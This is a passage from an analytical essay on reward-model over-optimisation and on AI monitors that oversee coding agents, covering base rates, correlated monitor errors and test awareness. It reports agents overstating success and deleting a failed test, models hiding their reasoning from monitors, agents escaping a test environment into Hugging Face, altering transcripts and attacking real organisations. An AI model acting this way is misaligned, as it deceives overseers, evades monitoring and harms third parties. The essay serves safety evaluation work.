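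The theorem shows that a dangerous reward model with a low error exists, not that training will produce one or that the other model will learn to exploit its faults. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses what reinforcement learning does in a limited time. In the simplest version of the paper's mathematical model, the push towards an output equals its current probability multiplied by how far its score is above average. A bad output with a probability of 0.001 and a score 1 point above average gets a push of 0.001. One with a probability of 0.3 and a score only 0.2 above average gets a push of 0.06, 60 times as much.

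They prove that errors on initially rare outputs barely affect the result if training is short enough. As training gets longer, these outputs have to be exponentially rarer. The proof covers a single prompt and a simplified kind of model. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning may pass over the one-in-a-thousand output that best-of-1,000 sampling finds 63 per cent of the time. It gives little reassurance about flattery, because flattery was probably common in GPT-4o's answers before the update.

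### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it ranks the better answer first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the results of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results when optimised.

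Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark, in which the reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. They also tried 17 reward models in reinforcement learning. Low benchmark scores predicted poor results there, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. A developer therefore can't simply pick the top-ranked reward model.

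Results from 2026 are even less encouraging. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative, between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement. Excluding mistakes that are unlikely to affect training usually raised the correlations, but they stayed below 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 for three benchmarks, including its own.

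*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between responses. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train a copy of the same language model. Both copies earned steadily higher rewards, but one kept improving while the other got much worse.

The two reward models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. On one benchmark, the reward model behind the failed run gave an unsound reason for 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other. For example, a reward model might choose the kinder of two replies because that reply had bullet points. A model trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points instead of being kind. The comparison covers only two reward models, and another LLM assessed the reasons, but it gives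 developers a way to check whether reasons are sound, which accuracy doesn't measure. Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, and report that models trained with these reward models performed better.

### Limits on drift, and combined scores

The most common safeguard is to limit how far the trained model may drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality is at most

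σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the limit on the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

If *p* is 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent. In experiments with a large reward model as the gold standard, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. Making strong optimisation safe by collecting more comparisons therefore takes a great deal of data.

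A limit on drift doesn't always work. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward within the limit while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested didn't appear to have such errors. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that limiting a different measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence, often prevents the problem better, because it puts a much heavier penalty on outputs that the original model would hardly ever produce.

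Training the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve from 2022 also fits these methods' results well.

Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models and use, say, the lowest score. If three reward models each overrate 0.1 per cent of outputs independently, all three overrate only one output in a billion. But if they share a tenth of their errors, a best-of-1,000 sample will still include an output that all three overrate 9.5 per cent of the time. Butler and Finelli's objection to combining aircraft programs applies here too. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles helped, though the title of one says they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models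 trained on the same thumbs-up data would presumably all favour flattery.

### Rubrics and checkable rewards

Another approach is to replace the overall score with a *rubric*, a written list of narrower criteria. An LLM judge or a program checks an answer against each one. A rubric for business advice could require the answer to name the plan's main risk. The rubric is a partial specification that people can read and correct. But the model gets no credit for anything missing from the list, and it may learn to mention a risk in a way that no user would take seriously.

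How the points are combined also matters. Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. When they gave half a point for each and one instruction was much easier to satisfy at first, the model sometimes learned only that one. In those cases, giving a point only for satisfying both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at first, either scheme tended to work.

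A program can check the results of some tasks, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running tests on code, but it can't check a letter of condolence this way. Rewards based on such checks are much harder to earn with flattery, but the checks have their own gaps. Shang and colleagues point out that maths checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the answer, and that tests of code are never complete.

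### Where the likeness to ISO 21448 ends

Several of these remedies resemble steps in ISO 21448, where engineers look for insufficiencies, modify the system and assess it again. Giving less weight to thumbs-up ratings corrects an insufficiency of specification. A sycophancy test covers a known hazardous scenario. Limiting drift is like restricting a car's operational design domain, since it keeps the reward model working on outputs similar to those people have compared.

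The closest match is retraining, in which developers collect new answers from the trained model, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and resume training. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a reinforcement learning run of distance *d* into *k* such rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up. New comparisons can correct errors on outputs that the earlier data didn't cover, but they don't help if the people making them prefer flattery.

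Unlike fixing a fault on the road, correcting a reward model can make other errors more common. Each correction changes which outputs score highest, and the next round of training steers the model toward the errors that remain. Developers therefore can't estimate the next round's error rate from the last one's, and the number of new kinds of failure still turning up is a poor guide to how many are left. They have to label outputs from each newly trained model, concentrating on those with the highest scores.

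A later, mostly harmless fault at OpenAI shows that the loop can also be too slow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and further training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the signal and filtered the training data. But OpenAI had begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, before it found the cause, and employees who tested that model noticed the goblins at once.

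## AI monitors that watch AI agents in use

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins because they were reading what the model wrote. Nobody can read everything that AI *agents* do. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running commands and editing files, and a large company's agents can take millions of actions. Developers therefore have AI monitors go through the record and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one frontier agent review the actions and reasoning of another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models.)

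Nobody can list every action a user would object to, so developers have to rely on the monitor's measured error rates. These rates are hard to estimate when such actions are rare.

### What the monitors read

A monitor can read an agent's actions, the messages agents send each other, the agent's *chain of thought* (the reasoning text it writes while working) or its *activations* (the numbers it computes internally). This list is from AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews. A language model can read the actions, messages and chain of thought. To monitor activations, developers often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise a particular pattern in them.

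OpenAI described its monitor for internal coding agents in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read each conversation in full, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of its end. It rated the severity of anything suspicious and passed such cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in place by October: activation probes, a review model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

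Anthropic now also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's activations into text, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Developers want such tools because the chain of thought may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AISI measured the same ability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with maths problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. An unchanged monitor may therefore do worse on this year's reasoning text than it did on last year's.

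AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### A hundred harmful actions in ten million

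Suppose agents take 10 million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 99,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,899,901 |

The monitor catches 95 of the 100 and raises about 100,000 false alarms. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of actions that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

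s·p / [s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Here, 95 of the 100,094 actions that set off the alarm are harmful, or about one in 1,050. Such an action is 95 times as likely to be harmful as an average action, but it is still almost certainly harmless.

Reading every alarm at five minutes each takes more than 8,300 hours, or about six years' work for one person. If the 10 million actions are a single day's traffic, the developer needs nearly 1,400 full-time reviewers. The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognise 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the false alarms, they will report about 1,085 incidents, of which 1,000 never happened. They will probably do worse, since people who find one real case in a thousand tend to stop looking closely.

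A specificity of 99.999 per cent would cut the false alarms to 100, and about half of all alarms would be real. A developer can usually raise specificity by setting a higher threshold for an alarm, but this also lets more harmful actions through. The useful figure for a safety argument is therefore the sensitivity at a number of alarms that the reviewers can handle. A sensitivity of 95 per cent is of little use if the monitor raises 100,000 alarms and nobody reads them.

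Adding a second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. If a slower monitor with the same error rates examines only the flagged actions, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, about 90 harmful actions and 1,000 false alarms remain. The developer misses five more harmful actions but has 99 per cent fewer flagged actions to review. But if the second monitor also flags half the harmless actions that the first wrongly flagged, 50,000 false alarms remain.

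OpenAI's alarm load in March was far lower than in this example. Over five months the company monitored tens of millions of coding sessions and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own staff's deliberate tests. No real conversations set off alerts of the highest severity. Fewer than one session in 10,000 set off a moderate alert, so the specificity at that level must have been above 99.99 per cent. This keeps the reviewers' workload small, but a monitor that missed nearly all misbehaviour would also produce few alerts.

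The severity of the base-rate problem depends on what the monitor looks for. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2 per cent of them and severe cases of evading monitors in around 2 per cent, though the two groups may overlap. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. At a base rate of 2 per cent, two out of three of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Human review is practical for common misconduct of this kind, but much less so for rare disasters.

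### Counting what the monitor missed

A monitor's specificity is easy to measure because almost all traffic is harmless. If the monitor raises no false alarms on 300,000 harmless actions, its false alarm rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure. In the example, five harmful actions are hidden among 9.9 million that raised no alarm, so someone reading unflagged actions at random would have to read about two million to find one. Correcting for an LLM judge's errors doesn't help at this base rate, because an error of 0.001 percentage points in the estimate of the judge's specificity would be as large as the overall rate of harmful actions.

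OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that its employees separately reported, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but people report what they notice, and the conspicuous cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure what share of cases the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many incidents occurred, including those a monitor missed. Suppose that a monitor's alarms lead to 60 confirmed incidents, and a separate audit finds 20, of which the monitor had flagged 15. The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 15/20, or 75 per cent, so the estimated total is 60/0.75, or 80 incidents. This assumes that the audit is equally likely to find flagged and unflagged incidents. If both methods tend to find the obvious ones,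 the true sensitivity is lower than estimated. The same caution applies to OpenAI's perfect agreement with its employees.

The alternative is to plant harmful actions in the record and see how many the monitor flags. If it catches 95 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity is 89 to 98 per cent. That interval may not hold for real cases if the people who wrote the planted ones guessed wrongly what a misbehaving agent would do. In March OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but the company noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI now lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system) among its methods. Recorded incidents are useful because a real agent produced them, but there are few of them and they cover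 only kinds of failure that somebody has already found.

### A simple checker behind a complex component

Cars also contain components too complex to verify, and one remedy is to have a simple component check their output. The complex component, called the *doer*, proposes an action. The simple one, called the *checker*, compares the proposal with a written rule and substitutes a safe action, such as braking, if the proposal breaks the rule.

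In the imaginary town-centre shuttle, the doer could be a learned planner that chooses the speed. The checker's rule could be that the shuttle must always be able to stop before the nearest solid object that the laser scanner finds in its path:

v·t + v²/(2a) < d

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *d* the distance to the object. If the shuttle takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², an object 20 metres away limits it to just under 12 m/s. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly, or prove that the program follows it. The proof covers every speed the planner could propose, regardless of why or how often it proposes bad ones, so the developer can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

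The checker still depends on the scanner, and it will stop the shuttle for a plastic bag. Within those limits, it is a strong safeguard and lets engineers focus their most rigorous work on a small program.

Some checkers enforce fixed rules on what an agent can do. An operating system can confine an agent to one folder, and a payment system can refuse to spend more than a set amount. Omohundro's gatekeeper similarly passes only approved DNA sequences. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several times to get round it before finding an approach that complied with the restrictions. But these rules don't determine whether the user wanted the agent to delete a file inside the permitted folder. That requires interpreting the request, and doing so millions of times requires a learned checker.

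A learned monitor has a measured error rate instead of a proof of correctness, and that rate may not hold for actions unlike those on which the developer measured it. If one in 100,000 of an agent's actions is harmful and the monitor misses one in 20 of those, one action in two million is both harmful and undetected. If a new agent misbehaves just as rarely but in unfamiliar ways, and the same monitor misses half of its harmful actions, that figure rises tenfold, to one in 200,000.

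Learned checkers also add errors of their own, as SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector did when it rejected the construction worker. And if a developer uses a monitor's alarms to train the agent, the agent may learn to avoid setting off the alarm without giving up the misconduct, which is the over-optimisation already seen with reward models. A written rule that covers every case does not have this problem, because an agent cannot satisfy it while still misbehaving.

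### Monitors that fail together

If one learned monitor isn't reliable enough, a developer can add another and respond to an alarm from either. For two monitors A and B whose misses are independent, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

With a miss rate of 5 per cent each, that is 0.25 per cent, or one harmful action in 400. Without independence, the formula is

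P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

If B misses everything that A misses, the result is 5 per cent and the second monitor has added nothing. The same quantity can be written with a correlation ρ, where *a* and *b* are the two miss rates:

P(both miss) = ab + ρ √[a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)]

| Correlation ρ | Harmful actions that both monitors miss | Compared with independence |
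|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 10 times |
| 1 | 5% | 20 times |

Even a modest correlation between two monitors' errors removes most of the benefit of a second monitor, and it can arise without any copying or shared code if the same actions are hard for both to recognise. Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful actions are easy to recognise and each monitor misses 1 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, and each monitor misses 41 per cent of those. Each monitor still misses 5 per cent of harmful actions overall. Even if their errors on any particular action are independent, both monitors miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² of the actions, or 1.7 per cent.

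The classic evidence comes from ordinary programs, in John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

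If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on some inputs as many as eight versions failed. The experiment used students and one small problem, so the factor of ten is weak evidence about other programs. The result is still hard to dispute as a refutation of independence, and the programmers at least had a specification to work from.

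Language models have more in common than the students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves.

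The 60 per cent figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not give P(B misses, given that A misses). It also comes from quiz questions, whereas monitoring is closer to the work of the LLM judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Those judges also shared errors.

A developer can use planted cases to measure how often two monitors miss the same harmful actions. If monitor A misses 5 per cent of cases, planting 2,000 will produce about 100 misses, and the developer can count how many of those monitor B also misses. A monitor that performs poorly alone may turn out to be the better choice for B. Suppose that A is a language model, and that a second language model also misses 5 per cent of harmful actions overall but 60 per cent of those that A missed. Together they miss 3 per cent. Pairing A instead with a probe that misses 40 per cent of harmful actions, independently of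 A, lowers the combined figure to 2 per cent.

This is a good argument for reading activations as well as text, since a probe doesn't depend on what the agent chose to write. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026), who builds such probes, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind making the same point. Measurement is needed to establish whether a probe's misses are unrelated to a language model's. Henry concedes that his probes recognise the presence of a concept, not an intention, and that he hasn't shown they work on agents that know about them.

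### When the model recognises the test

Planted cases and trial scenarios are good evidence only if an agent behaves in them as it would in use. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching.

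Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 scenarios like AISI's and the model misbehaves in none. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios is below 0.3 per cent. But in only 40 of them did the model not bring up the possibility of a test. Zero out of 40 shows only that the rate in cases like those is below about 7 per cent. For a safety case, the rate that matters is

rate in use = u × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − u) × (rate when it does not)

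where *u* is the share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test. If *u* is also 96 per cent, the original 0.3 per cent may be a fair estimate. If it is close to zero, the developer has 40 useful results instead of 1,000. Even those 40 are doubtful, since a model can suspect something without writing it down.

Anthropic's test of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised by Henry, shows that the difference can be real. The model took the harmful option in none of 100 tempting scenarios, but in more than 80 of them it said it suspected a test. That left fewer than 20 scenarios, too few to rule out a 14 per cent rate of harmful choices. Anthropic's researchers then found patterns in the model's activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, and suppressed them. The model mentioned tests less often, and when some of the patterns were suppressed it took the harmful option up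 to 8 or 9 per cent of the time, though most settings gave between 0 and 5 per cent. Changing the activations in random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

Anthropic replies that this did not reveal a scheming model. Its researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the worst setting was no worse than the previous model, at about 11 per cent. That may well be right, and it matters for deciding how to train the next model. But the figure of zero is still an unreliable guide to real use, which may lack the cues that led the model to pretend or reminded it of its principles.

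*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses models' awareness of tests in its section on fixed evaluations. To avoid relying on one kind of evidence, OpenAI also uses monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which someone actively looks for bad behaviour. Monitoring real work is the most natural way to avoid the problem of test awareness, because it needs no staged scenario. But developers learn how sensitive a monitor is largely from staged cases, and if the agent recognises those as staged, monitoring shares a weakness with fixed evaluations. Recorded incidents are better in this respect because they have already happened.

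A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI's researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

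*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real. I think it is right to count such failures against a model while giving little weight to passes in tests it recognised.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. The experts AISI interviewed for its May report were also divided on whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving produce meaningful evidence.

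### What a monitoring argument has to show

A safety case that relies on monitors needs more than a measure of their sensitivity. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for independent evaluators to test from inside the developer's organisation. Three of these are that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that they can themselves be trusted.

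A safety case's claim about monitoring coverage has to name all the places where agents run, because a figure for everyday coding does not cover benchmark runs. In March OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitor's reach. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the monitoring system in use when the report was written was not running during the incident. Had it been running, according to the report, it would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

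The rest of OpenAI's statement, about capability, is plausible, but it concerns an incident the company had already studied, as did Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with improved software. A fairer test would use incidents that the people adjusting the monitor had never seen. The records also need checking. METR, an organisation that investigated the break-in, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones. A safety case should therefore include evidence that the monitor reads a record the agent can't change.

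The safety argument should also cover how quickly the monitor works. A warning a day ahead would have been early enough at Hugging Face. But a review half an hour after a session ends is too late to stop an agent from deleting a year's work, however sensitive the monitor is. For such actions, the developer needs a backup, a permission requirement or a check in place before the agent acts.

A monitor is hard to trust because it is often from the same company as the agent, and may be the same model. Developers can test for one form of favouritism by planting the same 200 violations in transcripts from the monitor's own model and from an unrelated one. If the monitor missed 30 in its own model's transcripts and 10 in the other's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Equal numbers would be reassuring about these violations, but the monitor might have behaved well only because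 it recognised the test.

Once the agents are in use, the developer can adopt the idea behind UL 4600's safety performance indicators and record every harmful incident discovered by means other than the monitor, such as a user complaint. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity is 95 per cent according to the safety case, but it missed five of 20 reported incidents. If its sensitivity were really 95 per cent, five or more misses would occur in fewer than one in 300 such samples. Since people mostly report what is easy to notice, the monitor probably misses an even larger share of the incidents that nobody reports.
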